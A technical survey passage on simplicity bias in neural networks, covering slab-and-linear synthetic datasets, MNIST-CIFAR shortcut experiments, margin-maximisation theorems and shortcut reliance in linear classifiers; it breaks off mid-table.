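These results establish a strong form of simplicity bias, because a straight boundary has only one linear piece. For the Leaky ReLU, the proofs cover separable data that are symmetric, nearly orthogonal, or dominated by one direction, as in the three-point example. Experiments suggest that the effect extends somewhat beyond these cases. Lyu and colleagues trained networks of 100 units on 10 to 100 random points in 50 dimensions, without making the data symmetric. The networks' test error was within two percentage points of the max-margin linear classifier's at every training set size, but lower in eight of the ten cases, so the two classifiers were probably similar but not identical.

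Whether the bias helps depends on the true labels. Frei and colleagues consider a distribution with four clusters, centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and equally long. The first two clusters have the label +1 and the others −1, so every linear classifier has a test error of 50%. With enough noisy coordinates, the training examples are nearly orthogonal and therefore linearly separable. The network then fits every training label with a linear boundary and does no better than guessing on new data. If each class is a single cluster and the two lie on opposite sides of the origin, a linear boundary is optimal and the bias is harmless.

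The directions available during early alignment help to explain when a network learns something more complex than a linear boundary. Boursier and Flammarion note that most analyses of complete training runs involve only one or two such directions. In one exception, which uses four-cluster data like the example above, training on the whole distribution gives four directions instead of two. So the straight boundary in high dimensions comes from having too few examples for the number of coordinates, not from a limit of the architecture.

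Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient flow learns a straight boundary on their three clusters, and alignment may also explain this result. Under their linear loss, every example keeps the same influence throughout training. With the logistic loss, this is approximately true only at the start, so their theorem mainly describes the early phase. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also places simplicity bias early in training, when the network may still misclassify some examples.

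A small number of directions does not by itself improve generalisation. Frei and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10, a setting none of the theorems cover. With standard starting weights, the stable rank never fell below 74. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it dropped to 3.25, but training and test accuracy were almost the same as with the standard weights.

Lyu and colleagues also applied their theorem to a dataset based on the slabs of Shah and colleagues. A threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes, but only by a narrow gap. The second coordinate has three slabs, so separating the classes by it requires a bent boundary. If the gap is narrow enough and the positive examples dominate the average, a Leaky ReLU network that starts with small weights provably learns a straight boundary, even though a bent one would have a larger normalised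 margin.

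## Shah et al. (2020): networks that ignore complex features

The slab coordinates in the last example come from datasets that Shah and colleagues built to find out which features a network uses when several predict the label. Networks trained on these datasets used only the simplest feature, even when dozens of more complex ones predicted the label just as reliably. Shah and colleagues call this extreme simplicity bias. They conjecture that it helps explain why networks often fail when conditions change, because misleading features, such as the background of a photo, may tend to be simple.

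### The datasets

The synthetic data combines the linear and slab coordinates from the first section. Separating k slabs takes a function with k − 1 linear pieces. Some datasets replace the linear coordinate with a noisy one, whose value lies between −0.1 and 0.1 for a fraction p of the examples, whatever their label. A classifier that uses only this coordinate can do no better than chance on those examples, so its accuracy is at most 1 − p/2.

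One dataset has a linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and another has one five-slab and 49 seven-slab coordinates. Every coordinate determines the label on its own. The gap between neighbouring positive and negative values is 0.2 in all of them, so the simplest feature does not have a wider gap than the rest. Shah and colleagues placed the slabs symmetrically around zero and gave both classes the same variance, so the mean and variance of a five- or seven-slab coordinate do not distinguish the classes. They also rotated the data at random, so the features do not line up with the network's individual inputs.

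The image dataset is MNIST-CIFAR. In the original version, every car appears with the digit 0 and every truck with the digit 1, so either the digit or the photo is enough to determine the label.

### The shuffling test

To test whether a network uses a feature, Shah and colleagues replace the feature's value in each test example with the value from another example, chosen at random. The feature keeps its distribution but is now independent of the label. In the first section, we added a third coordinate to the four points, so that the label can be determined from the first two coordinates or from the third alone. If a network computes x₁ + x₂, shuffling the third coordinate doesn't change its output. Shuffling the first two gives each point the score of a random other point, so the network's predictions are right only half the time.

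Accuracy alone can miss a network's weak dependence on a slab. If the network adds a small contribution from the slab to a large one from the linear coordinate, shuffling the slab changes the scores but may not change any predicted labels. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the distribution of the scores before and after shuffling. They also measured the AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if every positive example scores higher than every negative one, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the label.

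### A theorem for one linear and one slab coordinate

The theorem covers a simplified dataset called LSN, for linear, slab and noise. The first coordinate, x₁, equals the label y. The second is a three-slab coordinate, which is 0 for negative examples and 1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones. The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The network has k ReLU units with fixed output weights of 1/√k or −1/√k, and mini-batch gradient descent trains the first layer on the hinge loss.

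After a constant number of steps, the test error is, with high probability, at most 1 divided by a polynomial in d. Every hidden unit's weights on the first two coordinates then satisfy

|w₁| ≈ 2/√k and |w₂| ≤ C/(√(dk)·log d),

where C is a constant. The slab weight is therefore about √d times smaller than the linear weight, up to logarithmic factors. It is no larger than one would expect for a single noise coordinate, although the slab determines the label and the noise does not.

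This happens because the slab's updates cancel. While every score is below 1, the hinge loss gives all examples the same influence. A unit's weight on a coordinate then changes in proportion to the average of y times that coordinate, over the examples for which the unit is active. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is always 1, so the weight grows steadily. For the slab, y·x₂ is 0 on negative examples and 1 and −1 equally often on positive ones, so the weight hardly moves. About half the units respond to each class, so when the linear weights reach 2/√k, the correct score is (k/2)·(1/√k)·(2/√k) = 1 and the hinge loss is zero. The network therefore fits the data before it learns anything about the slab. Early alignment, described in the previous section, works the same way, since the average of yx on LSN lies along the linear coordinate.

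The theorem has several conditions.

- The number of coordinates d must exceed a constant times √k·log k, so the width can be almost as large as d².
- The number of examples must be at least a constant times d² and at most polynomial in d. Each step uses a fresh batch that contains a constant fraction of them.
- The first-layer weights must start as Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1/(√(dk)·log²d), and the step size must be at least of order 1/√(log d).

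The constants in the proof require more than 10³⁰⁰ coordinates, so the theorem identifies a mechanism but does not cover the 50-dimensional data used in the experiments. It also describes the network just before the scores reach 1, not after the last update. In LSN, the classes are 2 apart in the linear coordinate but only 1 apart in the slab coordinate. Shah and colleagues write that the result also holds when the linear gap is much narrower than the slab gap, but the theorem as stated does not include that case.

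### What trained networks used

In the experiments, every kind of network gave almost the same result.

| Data | Networks | AUC with the simplest feature shuffled | AUC with all other features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear and 49 five-slab coordinates | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab and 49 seven-slab coordinates | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
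| MNIST-CIFAR | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks' scores also stayed essentially the same when Shah and colleagues shuffled the complex features, so the networks did not use them even weakly. With one simple feature and 249 complex ones, a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the simple one. Limited capacity or data does not explain this, because the same kinds of network learned the complex features with 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the simple feature was removed. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photos alone.

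The second row of the table is the most surprising. The explanation from LSN does not apply there, because no coordinate is linear and the average of yx is zero. In experiments, networks rely more on coordinates with five slabs than on those with seven, but the theorem does not explain this.

On the synthetic data, Shah and colleagues got the same result with four activation functions, with dropout, with weight decay, with starting weights ten times larger or smaller, and with Adam or RMSProp in place of SGD. Even when the data had just two coordinates, one linear and one slab, the network used only the linear one.

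The bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the linear coordinate had 10% noise, so a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the 49 seven-slab coordinates could reach 100%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of SGD settings for each of six networks and chose the best on validation data. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to about 50% when they shuffled the linear coordinate. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks had memorised most of the ambiguous training examples instead of learning a slab coordinate that would have classified them.

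### A definition for any dataset

Counting linear pieces requires data with known features. Morwani and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proposed a definition that also applies to ordinary datasets. Let P be the projection onto a small number of directions in the input space, and P⊥ the projection onto all the others. A network f has low-dimensional simplicity bias if

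f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x)

for any two examples x and x′, and if a separate network trained only on P⊥x still achieves high accuracy. The first condition means that the network's output depends on only a few directions, and the second that it neglects useful information in the rest.

They also proved that the bias occurs on a broader class of data than LSN. The coordinates must be independent given the label. Exactly one coordinate must separate the classes linearly, and at least one other must determine the label nonlinearly. The gap in the linear coordinate must be at least 2, and the gaps in the others at most 1. Under these conditions, if an infinitely wide ReLU network converges in the sense of Chizat and Bach, its output depends only on the linear coordinate, however many others there are. The network with the largest margin in the variation norm also depends only on that coordinate, so the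 simplicity bias follows from margin maximisation. A second theorem, for training with nearly fixed features, covers a single special dataset and requires a linear gap of at least 14.

In their experiments, Morwani and colleagues passed images, including photos from the ten-class Imagenette dataset, through a pretrained ResNet-50, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on these numbers, took P from the singular directions of its first layer with the largest singular values, and applied a version of the shuffling test.

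| Dataset | Directions in P | Accuracy | Accuracy with the rest shuffled | Accuracy with P shuffled | Change in scores with the rest shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 29% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 34% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 39% |

A few of the 2,048 directions therefore determine most of the predicted labels, for real photos as well as for constructed data. The other directions also matter, since shuffling them changed the scores by a quarter or more. The test covers only the small network on top of a fixed ResNet-50. One direction in the ResNet's output can combine many visual features, so a network that uses a single direction may still use both the shape and the colour of an object.

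### Groups that are harder to classify

Bell and Sagun (2023) studied a related effect in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*. They asked whether a network trained on two equally large groups of examples favours the easier group. They measured the accuracy gap between the groups first with a separate network trained on each, then with one network trained on both. The amplification factor is the second gap divided by the first, so gaps of 10 and then 12 percentage points would give a factor of 1.2.

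On pairs of tasks from CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller network. Simple networks like LeNet had low accuracy overall, which may be why they did not increase the gap. Making ResNet-18 wider brought the factor close to 1. The factor was highest early in training, so stopping early can increase the gap.

Bell and Sagun also trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photos of faces, using the same number of images and the same age distribution for each racial group. Accuracy was lowest on faces that annotators had labelled as Black, and in all but one comparison with another group, the gap was larger than expected from training on each group separately. Adding about 60% more images of this group narrowed the gaps. Showing its existing images twice as often also narrowed them, but by less.

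These results show that equal group sizes do not guarantee equal accuracy. They are only indirect evidence of simplicity bias, because Bell and Sagun measured difficulty by accuracy, and a group can be difficult for reasons other than complex features, such as poor image quality.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

Shah and colleagues tested two standard methods for making networks more reliable. One is to average the outputs of several independently trained networks. In one experiment, the data had a linear coordinate with 50% noise and seven-slab coordinates that were perfectly reliable. Single networks had a test accuracy of 75%, and ensembles of up to ten did no better, because all the networks relied on the noisy coordinate and made the same mistakes. Ensembles helped when every coordinate was a five-slab, because different networks then learned different coordinates.

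The other method, adversarial training, trains the network on inputs altered, within a set limit, to raise the loss. Shah and colleagues used ten five-slab coordinates with narrow gaps and ten seven-slab coordinates with wide ones. A classifier that uses all 20 can withstand changes of length up to about 0.62, and one that uses only the five-slabs can withstand changes up to 0.30. The trained networks withstood changes of up to 0.25 and did not use the seven-slabs. When the limit was 0.30 or more, a network would have needed the seven-slabs to withstand the changes, but training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

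On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to at least 98%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photos, but the table they cite gives an accuracy of about 50% with the photos shuffled, which would mean the networks relied on the photos. The column is probably mislabelled and shows the results with the digits shuffled.

Several later methods force a network to learn new features. Morwani and colleagues trained a second network on P⊥x, the input with the directions used by the first network removed. On the two-class version of Imagenette, the first and second networks shared 79% of their mistakes, compared with 96% for two independently trained networks. Averaging the first and second networks also gave better accuracy when the inputs contained random noise.

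Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to every layer. After each round of training, the method records the three largest singular directions of each weight matrix, then trains a new network from scratch that may not use them. Yunis tested the method with a four-layer network on MNIST-CIFAR by swapping either the digits 0 and 1 or the photos of cars and trucks, while keeping the labels. In the first round, swapping the digits raised the error rate to almost 100%, whereas swapping the photos had no effect. In later rounds, the error rate was below 50% with the digits swapped and above 70% with the photos swapped.

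The method therefore made the network use the photos, but error on ordinary validation images rose from round to round because the later networks could no longer use the digits properly. The method also failed on larger image networks. Yunis had more success there with an ensemble trained to represent images in different ways, but a version of this for language models did no better than independently trained models.

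Yunis points out that earlier remedies need information that is often missing. Giving more weight to misclassified examples doesn't help if the simple feature already classifies every example correctly. Methods that train networks to disagree with each other usually need data from the setting where the model will be used. Editing the images by hand, such as by masking their backgrounds, requires knowing which feature is misleading. Penalising complexity doesn't help either when the simple feature is the wrong one. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) tested such a penalty on MNIST-CIFAR, and with the digits randomised, accuracy was about 48% with or without it.

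### How extreme the bias is

The shuffling test shows which features determine a network's output, but the hidden layers may contain more information. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) notes that even if the hidden layers represent both halves of an MNIST-CIFAR image, the final classifier will favour the digit, because its features are more predictive and vary more. Vasudeva and colleagues' results support this, since retraining only the last layer of their SGD-trained network greatly raised its worst-group accuracy, so the hidden layers had learned a good deal about the photos. In their data, however, the digit did not always match the label, so learning about the photos could improve the network's predictions.

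This difference may also explain why the optimiser mattered in some experiments and not in others. Adam made no difference on Shah and colleagues' slab data, and Yunis found that Muon did not help on MNIST-CIFAR. In both cases, the simplest feature was perfectly reliable, so a network could fit all the training data without learning anything else. Adam helped in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments, where the simple feature sometimes predicted the wrong label.

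The amount of data matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares training to compressing the labels. Each feature has a total length, which is the number of bits needed to describe a classifier that uses it plus the bits needed to correct that classifier's predictions on N examples. A complex feature takes more bits to describe, but if it predicts better, it saves bits on every example and has the shorter total once N is large enough. If both features predict perfectly, the simple one has the shorter total for every N, which fits the main experiments of Shah and colleagues.

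Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where colour was a simpler but less reliable clue to the label than shape. Networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switch was gradual, and networks used both features near it. The theory is somewhat circular, however, because Marty and colleagues estimate a classifier's description length from the number of examples a network needs to learn it.

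Networks kept using the noisy linear coordinate although the slabs were more reliable, but this may not be a counterexample. With 40,000 training examples, 10% of them ambiguous, correcting the guesses on these takes only about 4,000 bits. A classifier based on a seven-slab coordinate could easily take 4,000 more bits to describe. If so, the same networks would switch to the slabs with enough data, and the 95% accuracy would reflect the sample size rather than a fixed limit.

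More training data can lead a network to rely on a worse feature. Marty and colleagues added a watermark to images of digits. It predicted the labels well in training but was unreliable on new data, and using it required the network to memorise many patterns. With a moderate number of examples, simplicity bias led networks to rely on the shape of the digit instead, but they switched to the watermark when given more examples.

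Networks do not always prefer the simpler feature. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of digits in which a lit pixel also revealed the digit, and tested them on images in which the pixel and the digit pointed to different labels. By the end of training, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often than the pixel, although the pixel is the simpler clue. The network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often.

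The starting weights can also weaken the bias. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slabs alone, then replaced an unused slab with a linear coordinate and continued training. The network kept using the slabs but also came to rely on the linear coordinate. When they started instead from a mix of the slab-trained weights and at least an equal share of random ones, the trained network used only the linear coordinate. Pretraining may help in the same way. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already contains much of what it needs to describe a complex feature, so it can switch to that feature with less data.

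Most of this evidence comes from small networks and constructed data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a frequency-based measure of the bias that does not need a specially built dataset, and uses it to study how the bias's role differs between image tasks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes experiments with Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on functions of a few bits, such as whether the number of ones is odd. The bias was strong enough that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which Transformers failed to learn the correct function.

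## Why the theorems do not show neglected features

None of the theorems on implicit bias gives reason to expect trained networks to ignore dozens of perfectly reliable features. Shah and colleagues write that earlier papers praise simplicity bias only because they consider "settings where all predictive features are simple". They cite the 2017 paper by Brutzkus and colleagues, the paper by Soudry and colleagues on linear classifiers, and a 2018 paper by Gunasekar and co-authors on linear convolutional networks (not the one on steepest descent discussed earlier). Their survey of related work includes Ji and Telgarsky's work on non-separable data and the work of Chizat and Bach, but they don't cite either for this claim.

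The criticism is fair to the two papers on linear models but not quite right about the 2017 theorem. It requires a linear classifier that separates the classes with a gap, but the inputs can also contain any number of slab coordinates. Shah and colleagues remark that LSN, their dataset with one linear and one slab coordinate, is linearly separable, so the 2017 result also guarantees a low test error there. More accurately, a simple feature is always enough in these settings, and the conclusions hold whatever the network does with the other features.

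### What each theorem assumes and concludes

| Theorem | Model | Loss | Data | Training time | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brutzkus and colleagues | Two-layer Leaky ReLU network of any width | Hinge | Linearly separable, inputs of length at most 1 | Finite number of updates | Zero training loss, low test error |
| Soudry and colleagues | Linear classifier | Exponential-tailed | Linearly separable | Infinite | Max-margin direction |
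| Gunasekar and co-authors (linear convolutional networks) | Linear network, fully connected or convolutional | Exponential | Linearly separable | Infinite | KKT point of a margin problem that depends on the architecture |
| Ji and Telgarsky (logistic regression) | Linear classifier | Logistic | Any | Infinite | Max-margin direction for the separable part, finite weights for the rest |
| Ji and Telgarsky (deep linear networks) | Deep linear network | Logistic | Linearly separable | Infinite | Max-margin direction |
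| Lyu and Li, with Ji and Telgarsky (2020) | Homogeneous network | Exponential-tailed | Any data that the network has already fitted | Infinite | Weights converge in direction to a KKT point |
| Chizat and Bach | Infinitely wide two-layer network with smooth units | Exponential-tailed | Any labels on distinct inputs | Infinite, with convergence assumed | Largest margin in the variation norm |
| Shah and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU network | Hinge | LSN | Constant number of steps | Low test error, slab weight about √d times smaller than the linear weight |

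Only the last conclusion mentions a feature of the input. The criticism also does not apply to the nonlinear results of Ji and Telgarsky or of Chizat and Bach, because neither requires linearly separable data.

### When a simple feature is enough

A linear classifier cannot use a slab. In LSN, any weight on the slab coordinate raises the scores of half the positive examples and lowers those of the other half by the same amount, so the max-margin direction gives it no weight. The same limit applies to deep and convolutional networks without activation functions, because a product of matrices is still linear. Theorems about such models can show how training divides weight among linear features, but not whether a more flexible model would have neglected a complex feature.

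The network in the 2017 theorem could use a slab, since two Leaky ReLU units can compute σ(z) + σ(−z) = (1 − α)|z|. But the theorem assumes that the data are linearly separable, so the simple feature w*·x predicts every label. The theorem bounds only the test error, which is zero for a network that uses w*·x alone, so it does not show whether the network neglects the slab.

LSN is an example of this, although the 2017 theorem does not apply to the version that Shah and colleagues define. Their network uses the ReLU instead of the Leaky ReLU, and their Gaussian noise coordinates can make an input arbitrarily long. But with 50 coordinates, only about one input in 40,000 is longer than 10. If we drop those inputs, divide the rest by 10 and switch to the Leaky ReLU, the theorem applies with w* = (10, 0, …, 0). This vector has the same length as w* in the earlier worked example, so SGD makes at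 most 1,459 updates, and with a million training examples the test error is at most 0.22. The calculation does not use the slab, so we would get the same numbers if the second coordinate were pure noise of the same size.

Neglecting features did lower test accuracy in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments. The linear coordinate was noisy, and the networks stayed near 95% although the slabs allowed 100%. The 2017 theorem does not cover this data because no linear classifier separates it. The later bound of Frei, Cao and Gu allows for wrong labels, but it compares the network with the best linear classifier, which has an error rate of about 5% here. A network with 95% accuracy therefore roughly matches that classifier, even if it ignores 49 features that each predict the label perfectly.

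### What test error and margins leave out

A bound on test error limits how often the network is wrong on data from the same source as its training set. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows that such a bound can be misleading. The inputs have d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as XOR that no linear classifier can compute. The third coordinate is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. SGD trains both layers of a ReLU network on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at every step.

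If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, then after about log(d)/η steps, where η is the step size, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the examples where the shortcut is right and to 0 on those where it is wrong. Its overall error rate is therefore about λ, which tends to zero. The network generalises almost perfectly by the usual measure, but it has not learned the rule that determines the labels. Roughly the same number of examples would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, so the failure is not due to a lack of data. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Once most examples are classified correctly by a large margin, they contribute little to the gradient of the logistic loss, so mainly the rare exceptions push the network towards XOR.

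Brutzkus and colleagues also mean something different by simplicity. They describe SGD as biased towards solutions determined by a small set of training examples. Their compression argument needs this property, but it does not restrict the shape of the boundary, since a small set of examples could also determine a network that uses a slab.

The normalised margin contains more information than test error. If a theorem identifies the network with the largest margin, one can in principle work out which features that network uses. Morwani and colleagues did this for the limit of Chizat and Bach, but each kind of data needs a separate calculation. This is harder when a theorem guarantees only a KKT point, because the same data can have one KKT point with a straight boundary and another with a bent one.

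*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden units directly, for two-layer ReLU networks that learn a linear function of Gaussian inputs. With four or more units, infinitely many networks compute this function exactly although their units point in other directions, and SGD started at any of them would never move. From small enough starting weights, SGD with one example per step nevertheless turns every unit towards the target direction or its opposite. The proof identifies this representation for finite networks, a fixed training set and a finite number of steps. For 50 coordinates and an accuracy parameter of 0.1, the number of steps is about 2.5 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the target is linear, so there is again no complex feature that the network could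 neglect.

### What neglect costs with three points

Neglecting a feature can greatly reduce the distance from the examples to the decision boundary, even when it does not increase test error. Suppose two positive examples are at (g, 1) and (g, −1) and a negative one is at (−g, 0), with g > 0. The first coordinate is a simple feature with a gap of 2g between the classes. The second is a three-slab feature that also determines the label, with a gap of 1.

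The best line through the origin is the vertical axis, which uses only the first coordinate and lies at distance g from all three points. Adding an intercept does not help, because the negative point is only 2g away from the segment that joins the two positive ones. A ReLU network with biases can instead compute

f(x) = 2g·x₁ + |x₂| − ½.

Its boundary has two straight pieces, each halfway between the negative point and one of the positive points. Every point is √(4g² + 1)/2 from the boundary. No boundary can be farther than this from every point, since this is half the distance between the nearest points with different labels.

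For g = 0.1, the straight boundary leaves a distance of 0.10 and the bent one 0.51. If the data source produces only these three points, both classifiers have a test error of zero. If the first coordinate shifted by a little more than 0.1, only the straight boundary would misclassify a point. The bent boundary's larger distance depends on the biases. A network without them has a score of zero at the origin, so its boundary can never be farther than g from the negative point.

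The example shows what a network would lose by ignoring the slab, but training on these three points need not produce such a network. In a ReLU network without biases, while the weights are still tiny, a unit with a positive output weight grows about five times as fast along (0.1, 1) as along (1, 0). Small starting weights would therefore favour the slab. In LSN, the many noise coordinates largely determine which examples activate a unit, so each unit is active on both slab values about equally often and their effects cancel. Whether a network neglects a feature can therefore depend on coordinates unrelated to the label.

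### Is there a conflict with Chizat and Bach?

Shah and colleagues cite Chizat and Bach's result that wide networks reach a maximum margin, then write that SGD can produce small-margin classifiers that use few features. The two claims seem incompatible partly because Shah and colleagues use "margin" to mean the distance to the decision boundary, while Chizat and Bach use it to mean the normalised margin.

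We can compute both for the three points. We measure the size of a ReLU network with biases by multiplying the length of each hidden unit's input weight vector (including the bias) by the absolute value of its output weight, then summing over the units. This sum is the variation norm up to a constant factor.

With g = 0.1, a network that uses only the first coordinate has a normalised margin of at most 0.1, because a unit of size 1 can change its output by at most 0.2 between x₁ = −0.1 and x₁ = 0.1. The function |x₂| − ½ has a size of 2.5 and a smallest correct score of ½, so its normalised margin is 0.2. The network with the largest normalised margin must therefore use the slab. If training converged as Chizat and Bach assume, the network would not neglect the slab in the end.

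With g = 1, the spacing in LSN, the answer is the opposite. The function max(0, x₁ + 1) − max(0, 1 − x₁) scores 2 on the positive points and −2 on the negative one, and its size is 2√2, so its normalised margin is 0.71. No network has a larger one, because no unit of size 1 can add more than 0.71 to the correct score averaged equally over the two classes. This function ignores the slab, although a bent boundary would increase the distance from 1 to 1.12. A network can therefore maximise the normalised margin here while neglecting the slab, which is consistent with the theorem of Morwani and colleagues. The two could conflict only when the linear gap is narrow. Shah and colleagues say their result covers that case, but their theorem as stated leaves it out.

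Even then, both theorems could be true, because they describe different stages of training on different losses. The LSN theorem covers a constant number of steps on the hinge loss, and SGD stops once that loss reaches zero, so the slab weight stays as small as it was. Chizat and Bach's limit applies to training that continues forever, which the logistic loss allows, and their theorem does not give the time a network needs to get close to that limit.

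Width is the remaining difference. The LSN theorem allows almost d² hidden units, which is far too few to cover every direction in d dimensions. Even infinite width is not always enough. To show this, Boursier and Flammarion built a dataset of three regression points, arranged much like a three-slab feature. The inputs are close to −1, 0 and 1, and the targets are close to 1 at the two ends and close to 0 in the middle. Two ReLU units with biases could fit all three points.

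Gradient flow on the squared error, started from small weights, first turns every active unit with a positive output weight in the same direction. These units then behave like a single unit and settle on the best straight line. If the middle target is 0.1, the network ends up predicting about 0.7 at all three points. From there, a new unit with a negative output weight would increase the loss whichever way it pointed, so the network never learns the bend.

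This is consistent with the earlier convergence theorem of Chizat and Bach, which requires a smooth activation function. With a smooth activation, the units of an infinitely wide network cover all directions throughout training, but they can lose this coverage with the ReLU and a finite dataset. Boursier and Flammarion left open whether the same failure can occur in classification, though they believe it can.

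### Whether longer training recovers the feature

In at least one case, a network neglects a feature however long it trains. Lyu, Wang and colleagues prove that, on slab-like data with a narrow linear gap, a network trained on the logistic loss learns a straight boundary even with infinite training time. Stopping training too early therefore does not fully explain neglect, but the result relies on positive examples that dominate the average.

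Tsoy and Konstantinov, in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found that later training can even strengthen simplicity bias. They studied gradient flow on the logistic loss, starting from small weights and using a slightly smoothed ReLU. Their analysis of early alignment needs almost no assumptions about the data.

For infinite training time, Tsoy and Konstantinov consider positive examples clustered around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the first two coordinates and negative examples clustered around (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the limit, only units along these four directions keep a share of the weights. The proof assumes that a network with four units, one along each direction, converges in the expected way. They support this assumption with simulations and a proof that the four-unit network classifies tightly clustered data correctly.

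In this theorem, however, the coordinates that the network stops using can't predict the label by themselves, because the symmetry conditions imply that every positive example has a negative counterpart with the first two coordinates swapped and all the others unchanged. The two coordinates the network uses form an XOR-like pattern, which is complex by the definition of Shah and colleagues. The theorem shows that extra training can remove directions learned only by chance at the start, but it does not address competition between a simple feature and a complex one.

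Their image experiment does show neglected features. They trained a ResNet-18 for 256 epochs on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR in which each digit always appeared with the same class of photo. At various points during training, they fitted a new linear classifier to the last layer's output on randomly paired digits and photos, to predict the class of the photo. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photos alone. With light regularisation of the new classifier, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points between epochs 64 and 256.

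Without regularisation, accuracy did not fall, but the new classifier needed much larger weights. This suggests that the information about the photos became weaker relative to the information about the digits but did not disappear. An accuracy of 45% is also well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the network retained some information about the photos. Longer training did not help, though, and a network whose training is stopped early may be a better starting point for a new task.

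*Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) gives a case in which the bias is permanent and helpful. The targets are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise, and the loss is the squared error. If the number of examples is at least of order d³·log d, then under restrictive conditions on the inputs and starting weights, gradient flow converges to a function close to the ordinary least-squares fit. This holds however wide the network is, even when it could fit the noise.

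In experiments with five input coordinates and 10,000 hidden units, this change occurred at about 3,000 examples. With 500 examples, the network fitted the training data exactly, and 69% of its units pointed well away from the least-squares direction. With 5,000, it no longer fitted the data exactly, and 91% of its units were closely aligned with that direction. The theorem makes it more plausible that a bias from early training can persist indefinitely. But the network ignores only noise, so we cannot infer from the result what would happen to a feature that predicts the target.

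There is also evidence that longer training can help. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the fraction λ of exceptions constant instead of letting it shrink, preliminary results suggested that the network eventually learns XOR. It retains the shortcut, and its units split into two groups, one for each feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a similar order for coloured digits. The network learns the colour quickly, and the digit becomes dominant only later, although noise in the data can keep the shortcut dominant.

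The constant supply of exceptions probably explains the difference from MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit always predicted the label in training. The loss on an exception stays high until the network learns something besides the shortcut, so further training can still correct errors. If the simple feature always predicts the label, then once the network has learned it, the logistic loss can only fall further through larger scores, which the network can produce by scaling up what it already uses. More data of the same kind would not add exceptions. For such data, changing the training procedure has worked better. Yunis forced each new network to avoid the main directions of its predecessors, and the middle layers of networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photos than those from early rounds.

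## Shortcut reliance when every feature is linear

A classifier, even a linear one, can also rely on a shortcut when the feature it should have used is just as simple. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on linearly separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, so we can work out in advance when that classifier will depend on a shortcut and what happens once the shortcut stops agreeing with the label.

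### A shortcut in 100 training points

Suppose that each of 100 training points has a stable feature equal to its label y, which is +1 or −1, so this feature alone separates the classes perfectly. Each point also has a shortcut feature, which equals 10y for 95 of the points and −10y for the five exceptions. Each point also has a noise component of squared length 200, in its own direction orthogonal to both features and to the other points' noise. The noise represents the incidental details that distinguish one photo from another.

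The max-margin direction is that of the shortest w that gives every point a correct score of at least 1. Let a be the score that the stable feature contributes, and u the score that the shortcut contributes on an ordinary point. On an exception, the shortcut contributes −u. The two weights are then a and u/10. The classifier can also memorise a point by adding a score m through that point's noise direction, which adds m²/200 to ‖w‖². To reach a score of 1, an ordinary point needs m = 1 − a − u and an exception needs m = 1 − a + u, so

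‖w‖² = a² + u²/100 + (95/200)(1 − a − u)² + (5/200)(1 − a + u)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 3a + 0.9u = 1 and 0.9a + 1.02u = 0.9. The solution is a = 0.093 and u = 0.80. The table compares this solution with two classifiers that do not use the shortcut.

| Classifier | Score from stable feature | Score from shortcut (ordinary points) | Memorised, ordinary points | Memorised, exceptions | ‖w‖² |
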